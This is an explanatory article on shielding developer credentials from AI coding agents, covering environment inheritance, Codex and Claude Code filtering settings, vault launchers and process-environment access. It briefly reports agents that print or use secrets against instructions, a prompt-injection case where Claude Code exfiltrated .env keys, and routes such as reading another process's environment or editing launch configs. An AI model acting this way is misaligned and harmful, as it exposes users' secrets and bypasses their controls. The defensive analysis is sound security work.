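# Keeping credentials away from AI coding agents: shell configuration, per-process secrets and deny rules

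## How a coding agent comes to have a developer's credentials

An AI coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, is a language model together with the program that runs it. It reads files, edits code and runs shell commands to complete a task. Many developers run these agents on their own machines under their own user accounts, which by default lets the agents read most of the passwords, tokens and keys stored there. These are credentials, which let whoever holds them act on a service. A credential's value, the string of characters itself, is called the secret. Developers can limit an agent's access at four tiers: the shell that starts the agent, the launch of a single process, the agent's own rules, and the operating system. How much each tier helps depends on how the agent gets the credential.

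### One tool call, from the model and back

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, does everything else. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the harness as the layer that gives the model its tools and manages what it sees. A tool call is structured model output that names a tool, such as "shell", and its arguments.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the list of tools, a note of the current folder and shell, and the user's message, then sends it to OpenAI's servers. The model returns a call to the shell tool with a command that prints the README. The harness runs that command as a subprocess (a program started by another program) on the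 developer's machine, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop repeats until the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool call.

If the command had printed a configuration file containing a database password, the loop would have treated the password like any other output. The password would now be in the model's context (the text the model reads at one time) and therefore on the provider's servers. The harness would also send it again with every later request. As of January 2026, Bolin writes, Codex re-sent the whole conversation each time, until the conversation grew long enough for the harness to replace it with a shorter version.

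Copies of any secret the agent reads remain after the session ends. Claude Code sends prompts and model outputs over an encrypted connection, and Anthropic encrypts the disks behind its own API. Under its May 2026 terms, Anthropic kept this data for 30 days for ordinary commercial customers and for five years for consumers who had allowed its use in training. Some enterprise customers could arrange for no retention. Claude Code also writes each message, tool use and result, including any secrets they contain, to a plaintext file in the developer's home directory so that the developer can resume the session later.

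### Where the credentials lie

Developers rarely keep credentials in one place, because each tool has its own habits.

| Place | What typically lies there | How a program running as the user gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables (named values that a program receives when it starts) | API keys and cloud tokens | It has them from the moment it starts |
| .env files in a project folder | Database passwords and API keys for development | It reads the file |
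| Dotfiles (hidden configuration files) in the home directory, such as ~/.aws/credentials | Cloud keys, tokens for package registries | It reads the file |
| Login caches of command-line tools | Session tokens left by an earlier login | It runs the tool, or reads the cache |
| SSH keys | Private keys for servers and code hosts | It reads the key file, or asks a key-holding helper program to sign a login |
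| The operating system's keychain | Passwords and tokens in encrypted storage | It asks the keychain, which usually stays unlocked while the user is logged in; macOS may show a prompt |

Developers' machines also hold copies of credentials that nobody meant to keep. Some evidence of how many comes from Shai-Hulud 2, a supply-chain attack, which spreads through software packages that other projects depend on. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analysed data from 6,943 machines that the attack had compromised and found 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places. It found more than ten secrets on 44% of the machines and more than a hundred on 5%. Each secret that still worked was in eight places on average on the same machine, including .env files, shell history, editor settings, cached tokens and build output, according to The Hacker News' *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*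 (2026).

These numbers can't be taken as representative of developers' laptops, because the machines were all victims of one attack and 59% of them were servers that build and test code automatically. GitGuardian also has a commercial interest in the findings, since it sells tools that find secrets. The duplication is probably the more useful finding, because a developer who removes the obvious copy of a key may well have several left.

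### Least privilege and ambient credentials

The usual standard for judging such an arrangement is the principle of least privilege, under which a program should get only the privilege its job requires. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credits the principle to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, extended it to every program and every user of a system. They argued that it limits the damage from an accident or an error and leaves fewer programs to investigate when someone misuses a privilege.

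Under least privilege, an agent asked to fix a failing test might have access only to the project's files and the password for a test database. It would not have access to the developer's cloud keys, SSH keys or package-publishing token.

When a program opens a file on an ordinary developer machine, the operating system mostly checks which user the program runs as. The program needs no permission of its own. This check protects users from one another, but it does little on a single-user laptop, where the text editor, the test runner and the agent all run as the same user. Security researchers call this arrangement ambient authority, and an ambient credential is one that any program running as the user can read without separate permission.

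Agents inherit the developer's credentials and pass them on. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which analyses agents as if they were operating systems, finds that credentials in environment variables and configuration files are not isolated. Every tool subprocess, sub-agent and MCP server (a helper program that gives the agent tools for an outside service) inherits them. Skills, which are add-ons that bundle written instructions with scripts, inherit them too. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) notes that many frameworks run skills directly on the user's machine, with the full privileges of the host program and without anyone authorising them to use any particular credential.

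The harness partly restricts what the agent can reach. Claude Code asks for permission before it reads files outside the project, and depending on its mode, it either asks the user about shell commands or has a classifier review them. But the underlying access is broad. As Anthropic puts it, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Users also tire of permission prompts. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. That figure does not measure how many approvals were mistakes, but at that rate it would be optimistic to rely on prompts as the main protection.

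Limiting an agent's permissions is difficult partly because nobody knows in advance exactly what it will need. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts agents with phone apps. An app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can declare a set of permissions when the user installs it, whereas an agent's task is given in ordinary language and changes along the way. Permissions broad enough for every task are broader than almost any single task needs, and an attacker can use the excess.

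The other difficulty is that much of an agent's usefulness comes from its freedom to act. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) argue in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* that an agent is most valuable when it can compile, test, read the errors, install what is missing and try again without a person approving each step. They conclude that the agent should keep this freedom inside a closed-off environment that contains no sensitive credentials, including the key for its own model provider. The agent depends on that key to log in but must not be able to see it, because a hijacked agent could give it away too.

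### Three harms

"The agent got the secret" can describe quite different events, and it helps to have a separate name for each.

*Exposure* is the entry of a secret into the model's context. If the model is hosted, the provider then has a copy. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) treats the passage from agent to model as a separate trust boundary, a point where one party has to rely on another's good conduct. The severity of an exposure depends mainly on the provider, how long it keeps the data, and what the agent does next.

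*Leak* here means that the secret goes from the machine to somewhere other than the model provider, such as an attacker's server or a public code repository. Whoever finds it can use it from anywhere until the owner cancels it.

*Misuse* is an unwanted action taken with the credential, such as deleting a production database or publishing a package. It doesn't require the secret to leak. If an agent runs a cloud provider's command-line tool, the tool uses its own saved login, so the action succeeds without the token appearing in the model's context.

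Any of these can happen without the others, so a protection may stop one and not the rest. An SSH agent (an older and unrelated use of the word) is a helper program that holds a private key and signs logins for other programs. It never gives them the key, so the key is unlikely to be exposed or leaked, yet any program that can reach the helper may be able to log in to the server. A token that can only read one repository can still end up in the context or on a stranger's machine, but anyone who gets it can do less with it. Limits on network traffic can prevent a leak to an unknown server, but they don't prevent exposure because they have to leave the route to the model provider open.

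Saltzer and Schroeder used *confinement* to mean letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that the program cannot release it. Controlling what a program may read is separate from controlling where the information goes afterwards, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same distinction for agents. In one of its cases, instructions hidden in a code file led Claude Code to read API keys from a .env file and then send them out through a command that the harness mistakenly allowed without approval.

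### Three causes

The same harm can also come about in different ways, and this affects which protections are even in a position to act.

An agent can expose or misuse credentials even when there is no attacker. An over-helpful agent trying to find out why a login fails may print the whole configuration file to check one setting, or use a token it came across because the token gets the task done. In the experience of Vyskočil and colleagues, agents told not to do such things only sometimes obey, and may apologise and then do it again. A written instruction is still worth having, but it does not limit the agent's access.

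Prompt injection is text that makes an agent follow someone else's instructions when the agent reads it. Coding agents routinely read text written by other people, such as README files, issue descriptions, code comments, package descriptions and web pages. Jha and colleagues point out that software documentation is full of legitimate instructions, such as how to install a package, so it is hard for any filter to pick out the hostile ones. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) connects the problem to the "confused deputy", Norm Hardy's 1988 term for a program that holds authority from two parties and cannot keep the two authorities separate. Here the two parties are the developer and whoever wrote the last document the agent retrieved.

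Malicious code that the agent installs or runs can steal credentials without influencing the model. If the agent installs a package containing code that steals credentials, that code runs as a subprocess with the developer's access. It can read the SSH keys and send them elsewhere while the model's context shows only a successful installation. Developers face the same danger when they install packages by hand, but an agent may install more packages, and do so more readily.

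Vyskočil and colleagues add the case of an agent that acts on harmful aims nobody gave it. For guarding credentials, this resembles prompt injection, because in both cases the agent's own tool calls work against the developer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that limits at the point of action should hold whether the trouble started with an attacker, a model error or a misaligned objective. That seems right as an aim, but a mechanism that inspects tool calls might stop an over-helpful or hijacked agent and may miss what a malicious package does inside a command that has already been allowed.

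### The four tiers and the evidence about them

At the shell tier, the developer removes secrets from the environment that the agent and its subprocesses would inherit. At the process tier, a launcher fetches a secret from a vault and places it in the environment of one process only, which is called per-process injection. The agent's rules include deny rules, which make the harness refuse any tool call that matches a given path, command or tool name. At the operating-system tier, a sandbox limits the files and network connections available to a process and all its subprocesses. A credential proxy outside the sandbox can then put the real secret into approved requests, while the agent holds only a placeholder.

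Specifications and vendors' documentation establish what a mechanism is supposed to do and, often more usefully, what it doesn't cover. Bolin, for example, states that Codex's sandbox applied only to its own shell tool and that MCP servers had to enforce their own limits. This evidence is fairly strong for the shell and process tiers, because the rules by which a program inherits its environment are old and stable. It is weaker for deny rules, which depend on a harness that changes every few weeks. No specification can show that the software has no bugs or that a developer has configured it correctly.

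Controlled tests can show whether a particular version of an agent, in a particular setup, reads a planted secret or gets past a rule. They are the best evidence on deny rules and sandboxes, though a result may not hold for later versions. Results also depend on the attacks used. According to an analysis cited by Jha and colleagues, published defences against prompt injection look stronger than they are because researchers tested them with isolated attacks that did not adapt to the defence. Jha and colleagues also note that most tests of system-level isolation used general office-type tasks and few used code repositories.

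Measurements such as counts of secrets in public code or on compromised machines show how common leaks are. They seldom identify the cause, so developers usually cannot use them to determine which tier would have prevented a leak. A good case report traces a single failure from cause to harm and shows which protections were in place at the time, but it does not show how many similar setups ran without trouble.

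## The shell environment: what an agent inherits and what cleaning it removes

Of all the places where developers keep credentials, environment variables take the least effort to reach, because programs inherit them by default.

### From a startup file to a subprocess

Suppose a developer's .zshrc file contains a line that exports DATABASE_URL, the address of a database with the password written into it. The file is a list of commands that zsh, the standard shell on macOS, runs whenever it opens an interactive session. In bash, the usual shell on Linux, .bashrc does the same job. The password then reaches the agent's subprocesses in four steps:

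1. The developer opens a terminal. The shell runs .zshrc and stores DATABASE_URL. The word "export" marks the variable for copying to other programs; without it, the variable would stay inside the shell.
2. The developer starts the agent from that terminal, and the new process receives a copy of every exported variable.
3. The model calls the shell tool to run the project's tests. The harness starts a subprocess for the command and, unless it has a filter, passes on everything it received.
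4. The subprocess starts the test runner, which may start further programs, and each receives its own copy.

The test runner inherits the password in DATABASE_URL without anyone deciding that it should, because the operating system treats that variable as a name and a value, just like PATH, the list of folders where the shell looks for programs. A malicious package that loads during the tests can read the password without opening a file. If a command prints the environment, a common way to debug a failing build, the password enters the model's context.

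Because each process has its own copy, deleting the line from .zshrc doesn't affect terminals and agents that are already running. Claude Code reads shell variables only at startup, according to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, so the developer has to relaunch it from a new terminal.

The operating system lets a program choose which variables to pass to another program it starts. A developer can therefore shorten the list at step 1 by removing the export, at step 2 by launching the agent from a clean environment, or at step 3 by having the harness filter what it passes on.

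### Shortening the list before the agent starts

Removing the export is the most thorough option because it works for every agent and every other program on the machine. The developer then needs another way, such as a vault launcher, to give the password to the one program that uses it.

Developers can easily miss a copy, though, because zsh and bash each read several startup files and harnesses have their own places to set variables. Claude Code's settings files can contain an "env" block, which applies however the developer launched the agent and overrides any value from the shell. One of these files goes into source control with the project, so a password in it would reach everyone who can see the code.

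A developer who wants to keep exported variables for their own work can start the agent in an empty environment and add only a short list of permitted variables. A wrapper in Apache Magpie's *tools/agent-isolation/* does this for Claude Code. Bernstein, a program that launches and coordinates coding agents, also uses a list of permitted variables. Bernstein's *Environment variable isolation* explains that without this list, every agent would inherit the database addresses, build-system tokens and API keys that the operator had loaded.

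For automated jobs that run code from a repository, OpenAI recommends setting Codex's API key only for the command that needs it. A key set for the whole job would also be available to every other step.

A clean launch has two weaknesses. First, the agent needs a credential for its own model provider, and if that credential is an environment variable, it has to be on the permitted list, so the agent's subprocesses inherit it too. Second, the exports remain in the startup files, so a subprocess that opens a new shell may reload the variables from those files. Vaughan, in *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (April 2026), warns about this for login shells, which read additional startup files. Codex lets the model request a login shell by default, and OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists turning this off as optional hardening.

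OpenAI can be stricter on its own servers than on a laptop, where setup and the agent's work are not separate stages. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex cloud, the hosted version of the agent, makes secrets available only during setup, when it installs the project's dependencies, and removes them before the agent begins work.

### What Codex passes on

Codex's own filter is a group of settings called `shell_environment_policy`, which controls the variables that Codex gives to the subprocesses it launches. Guides disagree about how it works, partly because OpenAI's documentation has changed. The sample configuration current in September 2026, OpenAI's *示例配置*, gives this order:

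1. `inherit` chooses the starting list. "All" copies everything Codex received, "core" keeps a small basic set, and "none" starts empty.
2. If `ignore_default_excludes` is false, Codex removes every variable whose name contains KEY, SECRET or TOKEN.
3. Codex removes variables that match the developer's exclude patterns, such as `AWS_*`, where the asterisk stands for any characters.
4. Codex adds the values listed under `set`, replacing any existing values with the same names.
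5. If the developer has written any include patterns, Codex removes every variable that matches none of them, even one that `set` has just added.

Developers now write the patterns in a table called `filters` and mark each as "exclude" or "include". OpenAI calls the separate `exclude` and `include_only` lists legacy settings and warns against mixing them with `filters` in the same configuration layer.

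By default, `inherit` is "all" and `ignore_default_excludes` is true, so Codex filters nothing until the developer writes a policy. The second setting is easy to misread because "true" turns the name filter off. The sample includes the line with the value "false", so a developer who copies it turns the filter on.

The documented defaults used to be stricter. Codex at first passed on only the core set, to avoid leaking credentials, until a code change titled *feat* made "all" the default. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* still described the name filter as on by default, as did Vaughan's guide from the month before. It is unclear whether OpenAI later changed the software or corrected its documentation. Either way, developers who want the filter should turn it on explicitly.

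The order of the last two steps has also changed. In May, OpenAI's documentation said that values under `set` "always win", whereas now an include pattern can remove them. An example in *Advanced Configuration* starts from "none", sets PATH and MY_FLAG, then includes only PATH and HOME. A subprocess would receive PATH and MY_FLAG under the May rule, but only PATH under the September order.

HOME is missing in both cases because an include pattern only keeps variables that are already on the list. Vaughan's recipe for passing a token to Sentry, an error-tracking service, seems to fail for the same reason. It starts from "core", which doesn't contain the token, and then includes the token by name, so the token isn't passed under either version of the order. Starting from "all" with the same include patterns should work, provided the name filter is off.

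### Six variables under the policy

The table applies these rules to six variables that a developer might plausibly have exported, with no patterns of the developer's own.

| Variable | What it holds | Default settings | Name filter on | "Core" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATH | Folders to search for programs | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY | Amazon cloud key | Kept | Removed | Removed |
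| GITHUB_TOKEN | Token for the code host GitHub | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| DATABASE_URL | Database address, with password | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| PGPASSWORD | Password for a PostgreSQL database | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| KEYBOARD_LAYOUT | A harmless preference | Kept | Removed | Removed |

The name filter removes two of the four secrets. It misses DATABASE_URL and PGPASSWORD because neither name contains any of the three words, and it removes KEYBOARD_LAYOUT because "keyboard" begins with "key". The filter checks only names, so the password in the value of DATABASE_URL doesn't trigger it.

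According to Vaughan's April list, "core" keeps only PATH, HOME, USER, SHELL, TERM, LANG and the variables beginning with LC_. These hold details such as the user's folder, terminal type and language.

A developer who prefers to start from "all" can correct the filter's three mistakes by hand:

```toml
[shell_environment_policy]
inherit = "all"
ignore_default_excludes = false
set = { KEYBOARD_LAYOUT = "us" }

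[shell_environment_policy.filters]
"DATABASE_URL" = "exclude"
"*PASSWORD*" = "exclude"
```

This works for these six, but the next secret with an unusual name will get through. A longer list of suspicious words helps somewhat. Another coding agent, dirge, also removes variables whose names contain PASSWORD, PASS, CRED or AUTH, which catches PGPASSWORD but not DATABASE_URL. Taken literally, the rule would also remove GIT_AUTHOR_NAME, which contains "auth" but only holds the name Git writes on a commit.

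The alternative is to permit named variables and remove everything else, as "core" and Bernstein do. Dirge's developers rejected this because the tools for Rust, Go and Python each rely on their own variables, and a fixed list of permitted names would break them. They accept that their filter will sometimes remove harmless variables.

For credentials, a short list of permitted environment variables, extended when a tool fails without one, seems a better starting point than a list of forbidden variables, at least on a project whose tools don't change often. If the permitted list omits a variable that a tool needs, the tool fails and the developer finds out, but if the forbidden list omits a secret, everything works and the secret goes through unnoticed.

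Vaughan describes a GitHub issue about tools that needed a variable such as GITHUB_TOKEN or SENTRY_API_TOKEN. When Codex removed the variable, the tools failed with an "authentication failed" error, with no sign that Codex was the cause. Such failures may be one reason Codex's filter is now off by default.

Vaughan suggests investigating by having Codex print its whole environment with `inherit` set to "all". That would expose any secret the filter missed. Printing only the variables' names would answer the same question.

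### Claude Code's switch

Claude Code has a simpler control, the variable CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB. Setting it to 1 removes credentials from the environments of shell commands, hooks (scripts that the harness runs at set moments) and MCP servers that run on the same machine. Anthropic says this covers Anthropic and cloud provider credentials, credentials embedded in package registry URLs, and "any other variable that Claude Code recognizes as a credential".

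In the example, AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY should therefore be removed. Unlike Codex's filter, the registry rule applies to secrets inside an address. But Anthropic doesn't define "recognizes", so it's unclear whether DATABASE_URL and PGPASSWORD would be removed too.

It is also unclear whether the filter removes GITHUB_TOKEN. *Module subprocess_env*, the May 2026 documentation of a third-party port of this feature, says that the filter deliberately leaves the token in place because scripts need it to call GitHub and, in GitHub's automated jobs, it expires when the job ends. Anthropic's current wording is broader, so this exception may no longer apply. The point about expiry would also be weaker on a laptop, where a developer's personal token can last for months.

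The main Claude Code process keeps its credentials because it needs them to call the model. On Linux, a program can ordinarily read the environment of another process that belongs to the same user through /proc, a folder of information about running processes. The setting prevents this by running shell commands in a separate process namespace, where they can't see processes outside it. The agent's commands also can't list or stop those processes, which could be a nuisance if the developer wants the agent to restart a server running in another terminal. Anthropic describes this isolation only for Linux and only for shell commands, so hooks and MCP servers apparently run without it.

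Developers normally have to turn on the switch themselves. The version of Claude Code for GitHub's automated jobs turns it on when a project allows people without write access to trigger the agent. Text from these people is the most likely to contain a prompt injection.

For a secret that the switch may miss, a developer can set the variable to an empty value in the settings file, though they can't remove it there. The empty value replaces the one from the shell and passes to subprocesses. Anthropic suggests this for overriding an unwanted choice of model provider, but it should also blank out DATABASE_URL. An organisation could do the same for all its developers through centrally managed settings, which take precedence over their own. Like an exclude pattern, this only works for variables that somebody has thought to name.

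### Codex's shell snapshots

A filter on subprocesses doesn't help much if the harness also saves the variables to a file. In July 2026, users reported that Codex was doing this. The file was a shell snapshot, a saved copy of the shell's state that OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* describes as a way to speed up repeated commands. Vaughan's *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* reports that, at the start of a session, Codex ran the developer's .zshrc or .bashrc, wrote the resulting exports to a plaintext file in its own folder, and reused them for later commands. It left out only PWD and OLDPWD, which hold the current and previous folders. The file would have contained all six variables from the example.

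The subprocess policy did not apply to the snapshots. A strict policy would keep the variable out of a subprocess's environment, but the subprocess could still read the secret from the snapshot file, as Vaughan's account of the risk implies. Vaughan's claim that such a policy would still prevent the agent from using the saved credentials at runtime therefore seems too strong. Launching Codex from a clean environment would not have helped much either, because Codex ran the startup file itself.

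Even developers who stored no secrets in their startup files could be affected. Some have a line in .zshrc that fetches a secret from a password manager each time a shell opens. Creating the snapshot also ran that line, which on macOS could bring up an unexpected fingerprint prompt. If the developer approved the prompt and the line exported the secret, it would have ended up in the snapshot.

Users described the problem in two GitHub issues, on 3 and 11 July. The second included a proposed fix that would remove variables with specific names, including DATABASE_URL and PGPASSWORD, and any whose name ends in _TOKEN, _SECRET, _PASSWORD or _API_KEY. It would handle the six variables better than the subprocess filter, removing all four secrets and keeping KEYBOARD_LAYOUT.

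According to Vaughan, OpenAI had not fixed the problem by 20 July 2026. OpenAI's September sample configuration still lists shell snapshots among Codex's features without specifying which variables they leave out, so it is unclear whether a fix followed. Developers can search the snapshot folder for secrets, replace any credentials they find, and turn the feature off in Codex's settings. Vaughan also recommends tighter permissions on the folder, which keep out other users of the machine but not the agent or MCP servers running under the developer's account.

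### Where a clean environment stops helping

Cleaning the environment reliably stops passive inheritance, in which a program has a secret only because the program that started it did. A command that prints the environment then exposes much less, and a malicious package that collects environment variables finds little of value. Sandboxing alone doesn't always achieve this. In the coding agent koda, every sandboxed shell command inherited all of the agent's variables until the developers added a filter.

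Files are the larger problem. If the developer cleans the environment at step 2 or 3 but leaves the export in .zshrc, any program that opens the file can still read the password in plain text. Cleaning the environment also leaves .env files, SSH keys and the login caches of command-line tools in place.

Some tools read these files automatically. When Amazon's command-line tool doesn't find a key in the environment, it looks in ~/.aws/credentials, so after AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY is removed, the agent may still have access to the cloud account through a different credential, possibly a more powerful one.

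Other tools will stop working. Tests that need DATABASE_URL will fail, and an agent trying to fix the connection error may look for the password in the project's .env file. It would then have read a secret that it had previously only inherited. Cleaning the environment therefore works best when the developer also arranges for the test runner to get the password another way.

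## Giving a secret to one process: vault launchers and narrow credentials

A project's tests may need `DATABASE_URL` even if the developer doesn't want the agent and its other subprocesses to have it. Per-process injection can give the variable to the test runner only. The password manager 1Password includes a launcher for this, `op run`, in its command-line tool.

### From a reference to a running process

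The developer first stores the database address in 1Password. In the project's configuration file, here called test.env, a secret reference then replaces the value:

```
DATABASE_URL="op://agents/test-database/url"
```

The reference names a vault, an item in that vault and a field of that item. Anyone who reads the file learns where the password is but not what it is. To run the tests, the developer or the agent puts the launcher in front of the usual command:

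```
op run --env-file=test.env -- npm test
```

Before `op run` can look up the reference, it has to authenticate. On a laptop, it usually does this through the 1Password desktop app, which prompts the developer for a fingerprint or password. When nobody is there to approve, it can use a service account, a separate identity with its own token. After the lookup, `op run` starts `npm test` as a subprocess with the real value in DATABASE_URL. According to 1Password, the secret is available there only while the process runs.

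Neither the shell that ran the command nor the agent receives the password, because a program passes environment variables to the programs it starts, not to the one that started it. The test runner's subprocesses do inherit the password, so a malicious package that loads during the tests still gets it. The package doesn't get the developer's cloud key unless the key is in the environment for some other reason.

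How widely the secret spreads depends on which program the developer launches this way. *1Password and Environment Variables*, a page in GitLab's staff handbook, gives a narrow example and a broad one. In the first, an alias uses `op run` to give an access token only to GitLab's command-line tool. In the second, a command opens a new shell with all of a project's variables loaded. An agent started from that shell would inherit them all, as it would if the developer launched the agent itself through `op run`.

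The launcher `op run` also conceals secrets in a program's normal output and error messages unless the developer turns masking off, according to 1Password. If a failing test prints its configuration, this keeps the secret out of the coding agent's context. The filter presumably looks for the exact value, so it would probably miss a password that the program had encoded first, and it doesn't cover files that the program writes.

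SOPS and aws-vault do much the same. SOPS encrypts files of secrets so that developers can keep them in source control, and it can decrypt a file into the environment of a single command. The example in codeshrew's guide to securing coding agents instead decrypts the file into the current shell, from which the agent may inherit the secrets. The aws-vault tool keeps a long-term Amazon cloud key in the operating system's keychain and gives the launched program a temporary credential made from it.

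### A GitHub MCP server started through the launcher

MCP servers suit this method well, because the harness starts each one as a separate process and many of them need a token. Developers sometimes paste the token into the harness's configuration file, where it stays in plain text and may end up in a public repository. With `op run`, the same file might look like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
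    "github": {
      "command": "op",
      "args": ["run", "--", "github-mcp-server", "stdio"],
      "env": {
        "GITHUB_PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN": "op://agents/github/token"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

When the session starts, the harness runs `op run` with the reference in its environment. `op run` fetches the token and starts the GitHub server with the real value under the same variable name. If the agent calls the server to list open issues, the server attaches the token to its request to GitHub and returns only the list.

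Suppose the developer also uses an MCP server that searches documentation, which the harness starts in the ordinary way.

| Program | What it receives | What it can do on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and its shell commands | The reference, if they read the configuration file | Anything that the GitHub server's tools and the token both allow |
| GitHub MCP server | The token | Anything the token allows |
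| Documentation MCP server | The reference, if it reads the configuration file | Nothing, unless it obtains the token another way |

The launcher helps most with the documentation server, which doesn't need the token but would have inherited it if the developer had exported it in .zshrc. MCP servers can also turn malicious. Codeshrew recounts that a package called postmark-mcp copied a legitimate email server and stayed clean for 15 versions, then began sending its author a copy of every email. With the launcher, a server like that would have no GitHub token in its environment.

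The agent can't print the token by accident, but it can still use it through the GitHub server. If hidden instructions in an issue persuade the agent to push a change, the server will push it with the real token. The launcher therefore makes leaks less likely but does little to prevent misuse, which depends on what the token permits.

### Whether other processes can read the value

On Linux, a program can ordinarily read the environment of another process run by the same user from a file under /proc. Opening that file requires passing a ptrace access check, according to Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* (2026). Ptrace lets one process "observe and control" another (Linux man-pages, *ptrace(2)*). codeshrew's claim that the agent never sees the credentials, because 1Password puts them into the process's environment and bypasses the filesystem, is therefore too strong on Linux.

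So in the example, the terminal's shell doesn't have the token, but the documentation server may be able to read it from the GitHub server's environment. The GitHub server couldn't prevent this by deleting the variable after reading it, because the file doesn't reflect changes a program makes to its environment after starting.

Linux has a security module, Yama, that restricts ptrace. At one of its settings, a debugger can attach only to programs that it started or that have given it permission. However, the settings listed in the Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* concern attaching to a process, and reading its environment needs only a weaker permission, so a developer can't assume that turning on Yama protects these variables. Programs can opt out of inspection, as the SSH key helper ssh-agent does, but according to the same documentation, many don't.

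Claude Code's CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB setting should help more on Linux, where it would hide the GitHub server from the agent's shell commands, though apparently not from the documentation server.

macOS is stricter. In kernel source code from around the time of macOS 11, Apple's *bsd/kern/kern_sysctl.c*, the system leaves out the environment variables when one program asks for another's details, with a few exceptions. It includes them if the target program is not "restricted", if the user has turned off System Integrity Protection (a set of limits on what even an administrator can change), or if the program asking has a special permission from Apple. *Using Environment Variables to Find Escaped Processes* describes a legitimate technique that this affected: developers found stray test processes by searching for a particular variable, and *Using Environment Variables to Find Escaped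 Processes* (2022) points to macOS 11 as the version that got in the way.

The first exception probably matters most to developers. r-lib, which publishes an R package for inspecting processes, warns that reading another program's environment "usually does not work on macOS nowadays", but gives an unsigned program as an example of one that isn't restricted. Some non-Apple tools that a developer builds or installs may also be unrestricted, so it can be possible to read the environment of one MCP server but not another on the same laptop.

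1Password itself tells users to assume processes can access the environment of other processes run by the same user. This may be a little pessimistic for macOS, but it is a sensible planning assumption.

### What a launcher is worth against a same-user program

One could conclude from this that launchers aren't worth the trouble, especially since reading the environment is only one way to get another program's secrets, and blocking it leaves the others open. The Linux kernel documentation describes it as a weakness that a user can examine the memory and running state of any of their processes, and gives the example of a compromised chat program that attaches to the browser or an SSH session to extract more credentials. A program running as the developer can also change the files that control how other programs start, or wait until the vault is open.

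This claim seems right for determined attackers. A developer who needs to keep a secret from a hostile program has to run that program under another user account or in a sandbox, or use a proxy that keeps the secret out of the process.

However, many likely failures don't involve such determination. An over-helpful agent may print its environment while debugging, and a crude credential-stealing package may collect its own environment variables and any .env file in the project. With a launcher, both would often find only references to the secrets. In codeshrew's judgement, accidental exposure is the most common real-world problem with coding agents, although the guide offers no measurements.

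The launcher also shortens the time the secret is exposed. A password in a .env file may stay there for years and get copied into backups, whereas one in the environment of a two-minute test run is there only until the run ends. The gain is smaller for an MCP server, which may hold its token for a whole working day.

The agent must also take a deliberate and rather unusual step to read another process's environment, whereas a subprocess inherits a variable silently. A deny rule or a person reviewing the session might catch that step. This safeguard is far from reliable, because a capable agent trying to fix a persistent login error might regard inspecting a running process as ordinary debugging.

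A launcher is worth using against accidents and unsophisticated theft, but it shouldn't be the only protection an important secret has from an untrusted program.

### When the agent can query the vault itself

The vault may be easier to reach than another program's environment. When `op run` uses the desktop app, the developer approves access to a whole 1Password account rather than one secret. The prompt shows the account's name and the program asking for access, such as Terminal. According to 1Password's *Security model*, approval on macOS and Linux covers that terminal session, including sub-shells. It expires after ten minutes without use, or after 12 hours even if use continues.

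In the GitHub example, the developer starts the agent in a terminal, the harness launches the GitHub server through `op run`, and the developer approves the prompt, intending to release one token. If the agent's shell commands belong to the same terminal session, that approval could also let them read anything else in the 1Password account, perhaps including the developer's personal passwords, without another prompt. Locking the 1Password app revokes the approval, but the GitHub server keeps the token it already has.

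Whether the agent's commands share the approval depends on the operating system and the harness. On Windows, commands in a sub-shell need their own approval. On macOS, 1Password identifies a session partly by its terminal, so a harness that opens a new terminal for every command should trigger a new prompt each time. *1Password CLI*, a page in Nous Research's documentation for its Hermes agent, suggests that this happens in practice. It recommends running `op` inside tmux, a program that keeps a terminal session open, to get "stable authenticated sessions" with the desktop app.

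That page is a skill, a set of instructions for the agent. Its approach is nearly the opposite of a launcher's, because the agent itself signs in to 1Password and looks up secret references. This is better than keeping secrets in plaintext files, but the values can enter the model's context if a command prints them.

Some users have asked 1Password for narrower approvals. In October 2025, a user in the company's forum thread *1Password CLI vulnerability* called the command-line tool too "all or nothing" without service accounts. An employee replied that 1Password had designed the approval to cover every use of the tool, including managing vaults and adding users, so someone who only wanted to load a few secrets would authorise more than necessary. The employee recommended a newer integration for .env files, which limits local access to a set of secrets chosen in advance.

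The user was sceptical about a proposed fix that would show a separate prompt for every process, because developers would see so many unfamiliar process names that they would soon click "allow" without thinking. One vendor reported that users approved 93% of its coding agent's permission requests, which gives some support to this worry.

Asking the developer to approve specific secrets seems more promising than asking them to approve a process. In 1Password's autofill feature for Claude, the prompt lists matching items and the developer chooses which to release. 1Password releases those items only to that agent session, until it ends. The developer can see from this prompt what the agent will get, but not from one that shows only an account and a terminal.

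An agent that can edit the launch configuration could also obtain a secret by changing the reference to a different item or having `op run` start a different program. The launcher would deliver the secret at the next start, and the developer would see the usual prompt. An alias in a shell startup file has the same weakness.

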